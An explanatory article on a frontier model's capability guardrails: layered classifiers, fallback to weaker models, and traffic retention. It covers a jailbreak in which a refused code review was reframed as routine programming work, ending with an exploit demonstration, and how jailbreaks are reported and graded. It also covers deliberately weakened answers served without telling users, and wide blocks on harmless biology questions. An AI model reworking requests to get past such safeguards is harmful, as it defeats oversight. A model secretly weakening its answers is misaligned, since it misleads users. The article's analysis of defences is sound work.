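# Extending the guardrails on a frontier AI model after release

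## How a released model withholds some of its capabilities

A capability guardrail is a safeguard that prevents users of an AI model from using one of its capabilities. Developers put these guardrails on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their day) because people could use some of the models' skills, such as breaking into computer systems or designing viruses, to cause serious harm. The guardrails rely mostly on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check the messages between user and model and flag any that involve a restricted kind of task. A flagged request gets either no answer or an answer from a weaker model, while other requests go through as usual.

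Sooner or later, someone shows a model's developer a behaviour that its classifiers missed. Can the developer extend the guardrail to cover that behaviour while the model is in use, and how does it decide which behaviours to restrict in the first place? The fullest public record on both questions concerns Claude Fable 5, which the US company Anthropic released in June 2026, had to withdraw within days, and brought back with a new classifier. Much of that record is Anthropic's own account of its product.

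### One model under two sets of safeguards

On the same day, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies in Project Glasswing. That programme had been giving such defenders restricted access to Anthropic's strongest model since April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the two products, describes them as configurations of a single model. They share the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model can do, and differ only in their safeguards.

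Fable 5 therefore still has skills that its users cannot reach. A developer could try to remove such skills by leaving the relevant material out of the training data or by training the finished model further until it loses them. Anthropic instead kept these skills in the model and controlled who could use them. One test in the system card indicates how strong the withheld cyber skills are. For each of 50 categories of crash in the Firefox browser, the model had five attempts at writing a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to take control of the program. The test left out some of the browser's outer defences. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4%. Anthropic gives no separate score for Fable 5, because the classifiers fired consistently across the cyber tests and the questions went to a weaker model.

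Anthropic can tighten or lift the guardrail without retraining the underlying model, which makes an extension within weeks of release conceivable. But anyone who gets around the guardrail can use the model's full capability, as could anyone who stole the model. In the same system card, Anthropic (2026) concedes that a sophisticated and determined state attacker could have "a significant chance" of reaching the unguarded biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

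### The layers, in the order a request meets them

The first thing that matters is who is asking. A member of the public gets Fable 5 with all its classifiers on. A Glasswing partner gets Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement, promised biologists a further arrangement, in which a small number of researchers would get the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards still on. Schemes like these, which give vetted users a version with fewer guardrails, go by the name of trusted access. (How much Mythos 5 leaves out depends on the document. The announcement has safeguards lifted "in some areas", while Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a page for developers, states flatly that Mythos 5 does not include the classifiers that can decline a request.)

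The next safeguard is a set of classifiers, which at launch covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model by training another one on its outputs). A narrower set covered work on building frontier AI systems. Anthropic's system card describes a two-stage check for cybersecurity. First, a probe screens all traffic, using a simple detector on the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Anything the probe flags goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the two results together determine whether the conversation stops. The probe can be highly sensitive because a false alarm at that stage only leads to a second check.

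Anthropic also trains its models to decline harmful requests, so the model may still refuse a request that the classifiers let through. This training is part of the weights, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share it. Anthropic tested it with single prompts in seven languages across 16 areas of its usage policy. Without any of the safeguards that Anthropic adds at deployment, Mythos 5 avoided helping with 97.09% of the harmful prompts and refused only 0.03% of the harmless ones. Those are good results, but the model still gave some help on roughly three in a hundred harmful prompts. Fable 5 took the same test with its classifiers running and scored 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. The classifiers would make little difference here if they cover only a few technical fields, because the test covers topics as varied as violence and election fraud.

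The classifiers also check the model's output. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, a block can come before the model has produced anything or partway through an answer, in which case the developer should discard the partial answer. The description suggests that the same system checks both the request and the output, at different times.

Checks made partway through a long task matter a great deal. On ExploitBench, a test built on 41 real flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but on average only after 27 turns. The start of an attack can look much like ordinary debugging, so the classifiers may need more of the work to detect it. It is unclear how much a user could gain from the turns before the flag. Anthropic says in the launch announcement that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress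 on exploitation and hacking tasks, but the results it charts come from four other tests, in runs where nobody tried to evade the safeguards.

What happens after a block depends on how the user reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the user gets a notice and the request automatically "falls back", meaning it goes to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time. Software that calls the model directly gets a refusal with a category attached, such as "cyber" or "bio", and falls back only if its developer has set that up. Once a conversation has fallen back under Anthropic's automatic scheme, later turns normally stay with the weaker model for about an hour, so that each new message isn't blocked again. Opus 4.8 can also decline requests, as it has its own, looser cyber safeguards.

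When a blocked request falls back to Opus 4.8, the guardrail withholds only the difference in capability between that model and Mythos 5. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 wrote a working exploit in 8.8% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce a known flaw from a rough description, Opus 4.8 managed 78.1% and Mythos 5 83.8%. So a blocked user loses most of the exploit-writing ability but little of the bug-finding ability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* says that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete the high-risk requests, but going by Anthropic's own scores, that is true of only some of them.

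Anthropic also briefly tried weakening the model's answers without telling the user. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, Fable 5 at first used deliberately reduced skill when answering flagged questions about building frontier AI. The methods included altering the prompt and steering the model's internal computations. Developers and researchers were furious, and within days Anthropic switched this category to the visible treatment used for other flagged requests.

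The last layer is data retention. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar strength for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, and says it will not train new models on it. An attacker can split a job into requests that each look innocent. A classifier that sees one conversation at a time is unlikely to notice this, but someone searching a month of stored traffic might. Retention cannot stop the first misuse, but it can reveal new jailbreaks and mistaken blocks, which can be used to change the classifiers later.

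### Errors, margins and jailbreaks

A classifier can block a legitimate request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). In a false positive, a programmer might ask for help with a memory bug in her own code and get a response from Opus 4.8 instead. In a false negative, someone might obtain a working exploit by claiming it is for homework.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be harmful, and the provider blocks every request that scores above a chosen threshold. Suppose also that a question about why a program crashes on long inputs scores 0.3. The question gets an answer if the threshold is 0.5 but is blocked if it is 0.2. For a given classifier, a lower threshold means fewer false negatives but more false positives. To get fewer of both, the provider needs a better classifier.

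Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's post on the model's return, sorts cyber requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. Looking for security flaws is ambiguous, because defenders do it as well as attackers, and building a chain of exploits is harmful. The classifiers block both, along with a band of probably benign requests that serves as a safety margin. A request to check a short function for unsafe memory handling might fall within that margin, even though nearly everyone who asks is doing their job. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and expected this to frustrate people.

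The number of people it frustrated is harder to estimate. In Anthropic's early data, over 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback. That figure counts sessions rather than requests and averages over all users, so a security engineer or a biologist could have had a far worse experience than it suggests. It also doesn't distinguish false positives from correct blocks.

A wide margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, such as a phrasing that gets the model to write the file-encrypting part of a piece of ransomware but fails on everything else. A universal jailbreak lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards, such as a block of text that gets help with any forbidden request it is pasted in front of. Some jailbreaks get no further than the safety margin, so they unlock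 only things that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic calls these minor, and as of 30 June it put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far in this group. That may well be right, but the classification is convenient for Anthropic, which both sets the margin and decides what counts as minor.

The sources also define a "universal" jailbreak slightly differently. The launch announcement uses the term for one that works as if there were no safeguards, the system card for one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks, and the June post for one that opens "an entire class of harmful behaviors". A jailbreak that unblocked all cyber tasks but no biology tasks would be universal under the system card's and June post's definitions, but arguably not under the launch announcement's.

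### Later models, and OpenAI's counterpart

Anthropic has kept the design. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again share one underlying model. Blocked cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, while blocked biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5. Organisations apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

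OpenAI also gives selected users fuller access to its GPT-6 Astra than the public gets. The public version, which it began to roll out in September 2026, refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios had reported that June that the company already reserved unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted security researchers and for government and corporate partners.

### June and July 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. On 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, the US government put both models under export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and had lifted the controls on both models by 30 June. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier aimed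 at the technique from the Amazon report, as Poireault (2026) reported that day in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

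## What a report of new misuse can show

Anthropic responded to the Amazon report by training a new classifier, but a new classifier is suitable for only some of the gaps that a report can expose. Someone may have found a new way to ask for a task that the guardrail already restricts. They may have found a harmful task that nobody thought to restrict, or one that was harmless in older models but no longer is. The misuse may also be spread across so many requests and accounts that it cannot be detected from any single conversation.

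### Four gaps and their remedies

When a restricted task gets through because of how someone worded the request, the developer's rule is right, but its classifier needs training on the wording it missed. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention a recent example, a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The two work at the AI safety nonprofits MATS and FAR.AI and have found universal jailbreaks themselves. They say developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

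More training on the old rules won't help with a task that the rules don't mention. The developer first has to decide whether to restrict it, and may decide not to. After Fable 5 came out, a hacker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of its answers on sensitive topics, as SecurityWeek reported. The hacker also posted what was allegedly its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Anthropic has since explained that it doesn't regard revealing a system prompt as a cybersecurity risk and doesn't intend to prevent it. (It publishes the prompts itself.)

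Anthropic added a new restriction on help with building frontier AI when it launched Fable 5, but it did so on its own initiative rather than in response to a report. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the company was worried about the pace of AI development, while critics suspected it of trying to hold back competitors. Adding a new rule invites this kind of argument about motives, which mostly doesn't arise when a company blocks a new phrasing of a request that everyone already agreed to block.

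A familiar task can also become dangerous because models get better at it. Programmers were already using AI models to look for security flaws in code when, in April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at this for general release. Banning all flaw-finding would take an everyday tool away from defenders, so for Fable 5 Anthropic aims to block only "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Which flaws count depends on what those other models can do at the time, so a developer who receives a report of misuse needs to compare models before retraining anything. The comparison can also be a reason to loosen the guardrail, since a task stops being high-uplift once other widely available models can do it easily.

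Some misuse runs across many accounts at once. Techzine mentions an allegation that the Chinese company Alibaba amassed tens of thousands of illicit accounts to distil Claude into one of its Qwen models. Questions from any one of those accounts could look like an ordinary customer's. To stop this, a developer has to work out which accounts belong together and close them. Stolen login details cause a similar problem, as Anthropic explained in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The account is genuine, and a change in its behaviour may be the only sign that someone else is using it.

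### What the Amazon researchers found

Most of what is publicly known about the Amazon report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure whom Anthropic asked to read it. After Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems, the researchers presented the work as an ordinary programming task. The model then identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

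Moussouris describes the test material in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the firm she founded. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They needed several manual steps to turn the models' output into scripts that tested the repairs. She sees this as the finding, fixing and testing that defenders do every day, not as a bypass. The scripts she describes and Anthropic's exploit demonstration may be the same code, because a program that tests a repair can look much like one that attacks the flaw. Anthropic chose her as a reader and she signed an open letter against the export controls, so her account isn't an independent audit. But by her own account, she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

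An Amazon spokesperson told the press only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details of those discussions. The statement, which Nolan (2026) quotes in full in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, contains no findings.

Anthropic's descriptions changed over the month. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, hours after the company received the government's order, mentioned "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" but no exploit. Anthropic described the demonstration in its post of 30 June, after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. "Previously known" is also a poor description of the planted flaws. The researchers knew about them, but the model could not have read about them during training, so it had to find them,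 though they may have been easy to find.

### What other models could do with the same code

Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same things. According to Anthropic, many of them identified the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-source Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration. It lists eight:

- from Anthropic, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
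- from OpenAI, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Kimi K2.7

If these results are right, an attacker gained almost nothing from the outputs in the report, because a model that was already available could have produced them. Nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-source model. Techzine accepted Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics.

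The comparison is much weaker evidence of what else the technique could unlock. The one exploit was simple enough for Haiku 4.5 to demonstrate, so it couldn't show whether the technique would also unlock skills that only Mythos 5 has. A better test would use tasks on which the models differ greatly, such as the Firefox exploits. Anthropic reports no such test in its post and doesn't give the number of attempts each model needed. Its evidence that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos covers only the outputs in the report.

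There is reason to expect that the technique would have failed on harder tasks, since a long piece of exploit work would give the classifiers more to detect. The manual steps that Moussouris describes also suggest that the model was not carrying out an attack by itself. But the Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic had judged the unguarded model too great a cyber risk for public release. If people could easily get past Fable 5's safeguards, Fable 5 would carry much of the same risk. The disagreement is therefore about whether the technique would work on harder tasks, which a comparison on easy flaws can't show.

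Of the four gaps, the report best fits unforeseen phrasing, because Fable 5 refused one request and then did much the same work when it was described differently. How much that matters depends on the work. Anthropic's list of restricted uses, published after the model's return, treats finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk and fixing simple ones as benign. Exploit development is among the uses the classifiers are meant to block. Anthropic's description of the whole episode as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" therefore seems fair for the vulnerabilities but a little generous for the demonstration, even though weaker models could produce that demonstration too.

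Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the US government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. If true, this would put the case among the patterns of misuse. Nolan relays the claim along with Semafor's caution that the basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic's reply that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations. Neither the report nor the tests on other models could confirm or refute the claim. That would require searching the records of who used Fable 5, and for what, during the three days it was available.

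### How reports arrive

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the company's findings with senior government officials on Thursday 11 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Politico quoted a source who claimed that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Fortune (2026) reported that it remained unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards and when it first contacted Anthropic about the problem. On the day of the order, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, although Anthropic had by then seen a report that it believed was the source of that evidence.

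People who find a jailbreak can report it to Anthropic through two main programmes, both run on HackerOne, a platform that companies use to collect reports of security flaws. The biology programme predates Fable 5, and Anthropic announced the cybersecurity programme when the model returned. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) and, for the cyber programme, mostly from Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

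| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Anyone |
| What qualifies | New universal jailbreaks that yield detailed harmful information | Potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
| Payment | Up to $35,000 each | None |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Required | Not required |
| Publishing the finding | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Allowed once the researcher has agreed the timing with Anthropic |

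Participants in the biology programme get free access to a version of the model with the latest classifiers, plus a set of harmful questions that a jailbreak must get the model to answer. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy against an internal rubric. This gives researchers a good reason to look for universal jailbreaks, but the programme doesn't pay for narrow ones, even if they expose a dangerous behaviour that no rule covers.

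When a report comes in, Anthropic has to decide whether it describes a real jailbreak and how urgently to act. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity, such as developing biological weapons. The company judged that Pliny the Liberator's posts did not meet that test. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon report might not have met it either, but the company trained a classifier in response. It has since proposed a severity score for cyber jailbreaks to guide how fast it responds. In the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to cripple a power grid, it promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was setting up a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock.

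Government testers are another source of findings. Before the launch, US and British government bodies, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, none of them found a universal jailbreak. After the June episode, Anthropic made a voluntary commitment in a blog post to give designated US agencies earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, to share new safeguards for independent testing, and to hand over its threat intelligence reports (its findings on who is misusing its models and how) before publishing them.

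### Finding misuse in stored traffic

A pattern of misuse that runs across many accounts may go unreported because no outsider can see it. Anthropic has to look for such patterns in its own records, and gives this as its main reason for keeping Fable 5's traffic for 30 days. Some attackers make hundreds of attempts hoping that one gets through, and espionage or extortion campaigns may be detectable only when a classifier can examine many requests together.

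Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored material by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The new rule affected organisations that previously had "zero data retention", meaning Anthropic did not store their prompts and answers. Ordinary subscribers noticed no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

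Many of those organisations objected, especially those in regulated industries. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic changed its policy less than three months after the launch. The month before, OpenAI had announced a system for monitoring safety without retaining customers' prompts. Anthropic's replacement, planned in phases from autumn 2026, lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. Automated systems still search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, but they send their warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do.

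This protects confidential data better, and a bank may well notice sooner than Anthropic that a thief is using one of its accounts. But Anthropic could learn less about new jailbreaks, since the announced terms mention no duty to pass warnings on. Until the new system is ready, Anthropic is also letting eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. If someone misused one of those accounts, Anthropic would not have a month of stored traffic to search.

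### The criticism from outside researchers

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that people outside AI companies have no safe and reliable way to report a jailbreak. Among the developers they surveyed, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or have no such programme. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

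Gleave has had better access, because FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release. Even so, the companies dispute the severity of his team's findings, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee they will act. Someone without his contacts may also worry about legal trouble, since searching for harmful outputs can break a developer's usage policy.

The rules of Anthropic's security bug bounty exclude jailbreaks but give an email address for reporting them. The two therefore go slightly too far in claiming that a researcher outside the biology programme has nowhere to turn. An address alone is little assurance, though, since SpaceXAI had one too.

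Barton-Cooper and Gleave's objection to the non-disclosure agreements is stronger. A researcher who signs Anthropic's agreement can't publish a biology jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. It's also unclear whether the researcher may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. By contrast, Anthropic encourages researchers to report flaws in ordinary computer systems to every AI company affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness of the newer cyber programme to the pressure on Anthropic after the June shutdown. The risk of irreversible harm from a leaked jailbreak is a reason for more secrecy in biology, but it hardly justifies permanent silence about the existence of a jailbreak that no longer works.

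They also object that companies grade reports about their own products, often against rubrics that outsiders can't see. A developer that advertises its resistance to jailbreaks has a reason to give those reports low grades. They suspect that some companies ignore reports for fear of lawsuits, because a record of a known danger could help a future plaintiff. This is plausible, but their evidence shows only that developers care about liability, not that any of them ignored a report because of it.

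Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now:

- Limit non-disclosure agreements to the dangerous details, and let researchers inform governments and other affected developers.
- Publish the rubric for severe jailbreaks, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Keep reporting channels open all year for both cyber and weapons-related jailbreaks.
- Share data on jailbreaks and fixes with one another regularly.

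One longer-term proposal is an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. After a fixed period for repairs, the researcher could publish and collect a bounty paid by the developers. The clearing house would be modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into that centre's process, though it depends on developers' willingness to take part.

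The comparison with software works best if a developer can fix a jailbreak within the set period. Google has argued against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, saying that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can often block a whole class of jailbreaks at once. The Amazon case partly supports both views. Anthropic had a new classifier within weeks, but Moussouris, who helped to write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, thought nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders.

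Developers have done the most to meet the demand for a public rubric. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a common scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. The first version is open for comment until 21 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, and the forum advises against relying on it before then. The scale would make it easier to challenge a developer's grade, but it doesn't by itself give outsiders a say in the grading or release anyone from a non-disclosure agreement.

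## How providers decide which behaviours to restrict

Before extending a guardrail to a newly reported behaviour, a developer has to decide whether to block that behaviour. Anthropic published its criteria for cybersecurity soon after Fable 5 returned in July 2026. It explained its reasoning on biology, distillation and AI development in several other documents, and it revised part of that reasoning under criticism.

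### Four classes of cyber request

In its post of 30 June, Anthropic divided cyber requests roughly into benign, ambiguous and harmful. Its later list splits the ambiguous group into two, both made up of dual-use tasks, meaning tasks with legitimate and harmful uses.

| Class | Examples | Why it belongs there | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a water plant, hiding malware from antivirus software | Helps attackers far more than defenders, or can do very great harm | Block |
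| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits, breaking out of a virtual machine | Security professionals do it daily, but it imitates a real attack | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Mostly helps defenders | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
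| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, taking malware apart to study it | Little or no chance of abuse | Allow |

Providers mainly consider whether a task helps attackers more than defenders. Ransomware is an easy case, since a hospital's security staff have hardly any use for a program that locks the hospital's files and demands money. When the balance is closer, the possible harm can decide the matter. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise hiding from security software, but it prohibits the task because attackers do it so often and it can lead to so much damage.

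Whether a high-risk dual-use request is legitimate depends on who is asking and whether they have permission. A tester hired by a bank takes many of the same steps as a thief, such as getting in by an unexpected route and then moving between machines, and their requests to the model might be identical. A classifier can't check the tester's contract, and the thief can claim to have one, so Fable 5 blocks both. In the system card for Fable 5.1, the version released on 1 September, Anthropic describes this class as off limits "at general access", which leaves room for helping people it has vetted.

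The purpose of the work often matters more than the skill it takes. Debugging ordinary software is benign, and so is studying malware to see how it works, but debugging malware is prohibited. All three require reading code closely and understanding what it does. A classifier therefore has to identify what a program is for before it can classify a request to debug it.

The cyber classifiers don't cover fraud without malware, theft from cryptocurrency wallets or cheating in games. Anthropic uses separate classifiers for some excluded activities and doesn't consider others harmful.

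### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The scheme classifies vulnerability finding as high-risk dual use when it is high-uplift, meaning that other widely available models can't easily match it, and as low-risk otherwise. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit is high-risk regardless of how many models could have found the vulnerability.

Anthropic's case for allowing any vulnerability finding rests on security researchers' long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers from learning about a flaw. The US government has also generally favoured disclosure. However, attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or by studying the patch, and Anthropic gives this as its reason for blocking automatic exploit generation.

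The models' ability to exploit flaws also improved suddenly, which helps explain why Anthropic restricted exploitation. Its Frontier Red Team reported that Opus 4.6 was good at finding and fixing flaws but had a near-zero success rate at developing exploits autonomously. With Mythos Preview, engineers without formal security training could ask the model to find a serious flaw in the evening and have a complete, working exploit by morning.

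The rule about other models is hard to apply to a live request. When a user submits a file and asks what is wrong with it, nobody yet knows what the flaws are or whether GPT-5.5 would have found them. A classifier can only use signs in the request and in the model's work so far.

Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, for any user, but does not allow it to look for them in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that software companies ship to customers. A company that wants to secure its own product usually has the source code, whereas an attacker often has only the shipped program. Anthropic concedes that some people have innocent reasons to examine a binary, and Fable 5.1 blocks them too. Exploit development remains off limits to the public in either case.

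Anthropic's tests of the underlying model fit this change. The OSS-Fuzz test uses about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects. A model has to find a flaw in fully patched software and then get as far as it can towards exploiting it. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 wrote 221 working exploits. Any user may also use Opus 5, a generally available model, to look for flaws in source code.

| | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
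|---|---|---|---|
| Found a flaw in OSS-Fuzz (share of trials) | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Reached the top exploitation score in OSS-Fuzz (targets) | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Wrote a working Firefox exploit (out of 250 attempts) | 131 | 221 | 245 |

The three models are about equally good at finding flaws, but Mythos 5.1 is much better than Opus 5 at exploiting them. Letting the public use Fable 5.1 to find flaws therefore seems to add little to what Opus 5 already offers, while letting them use it to develop exploits would add a great deal. However, the OSS-Fuzz figures measure how often each model found a flaw, not how hard the flaws were to find. Mythos 5.1 could still find a few serious flaws that Opus 5 would always miss, and those are the ones Anthropic originally wanted to keep from the public.

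Anthropic compares each new model with those already available, so every release can loosen the restrictions on the next. Each step may be harmless in itself, because people already have access to the capability. But when a developer's own releases count in the comparison, the result partly reflects its own earlier decisions.

The risk also depends on how users receive the model's work. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the risk is highest when a user can talk to the model directly and try to steer it. Someone who can receive only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to misuse the model. Anthropic's Claude Security product, for example, scans a customer's code with Mythos 5.1 and suggests patches for a person to review. Any business on the Claude Enterprise plan can use it.

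### Why the biology restriction covered almost everything

Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all of biology and most of chemistry. In the launch announcement, Anthropic says it doubted that the narrow block was still enough because it had become concerned about well-resourced groups that might want help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work.

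As an example of the second, it describes a test with adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use for delivery. The model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Without specific training for this task, Mythos-class models did better than sophisticated models built for proteins. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, although shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in such a test.

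The June system card has more evidence of this kind. Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and gave each team 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three came from other fields. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Six teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and because all of them used the model, the exercise can't directly show how they would have done without it. But the results suggest that the model could make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, which worries Anthropic because needing such knowledge is one of the main obstacles to making new biological weapons.

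Even so, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, its upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-class experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached only the lower threshold, CB-1, which concerns helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. But it found the decision much less clear than for earlier models and thought Mythos 5 might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. It widened the restriction without first concluding that the model had reached CB-2.

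For this reason, Anthropic wanted to restrict more than weapons questions, but its initial block was far wider than the set of behaviours it considered dangerous, and it stopped people who were asking about their blood tests. Anthropic accepted this mostly to avoid delaying the model's release for other uses. It did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate everyday biology from dangerous research, and according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a better one would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

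On 7 August, after rewriting the rules for its biology classifier and retraining the classifier, Anthropic announced a narrower restriction. Fable 5 could now help users with laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons, and help doctors with more of their clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic's support page for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 adds drug design to the list and advises against using either model for professional biology research.

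These fields stayed restricted because legitimate work in them can look just like harmful work. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers know this and can present a dangerous task as ordinary research. It also cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

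Source code in a request gives a classifier at least a hint that the user is a defender. A similar hint is harder to think of in virology, where a vaccine maker and a weapons programme may need the same pathogen, equipment and methods. A mistake could also be much harder to undo, since a software company can often patch a flaw within days but nobody can protect a population against a new disease that quickly. These differences make stricter limits in biology reasonable, but the limits also block the people with the most to gain from the model's biological skills.

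### Distillation

A request to solve a geometry problem step by step is harmless in itself, but thousands of such answers could help a competitor train a model, a practice known as distillation. In its launch announcement, Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities for competing models in authoritarian countries. It says it is worried that the resulting models would be nearly as capable as Fable 5 and might lack its safeguards.

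The four cyber classes would be little help in detecting distillation, because an attempt can involve questions on any subject. The pattern of requests, or an effort to obtain something that ordinary users rarely need, is more likely to reveal it. One example on Anthropic's support page is an attempt to extract the model's summarised thinking, a condensed version of its reasoning before it answers.

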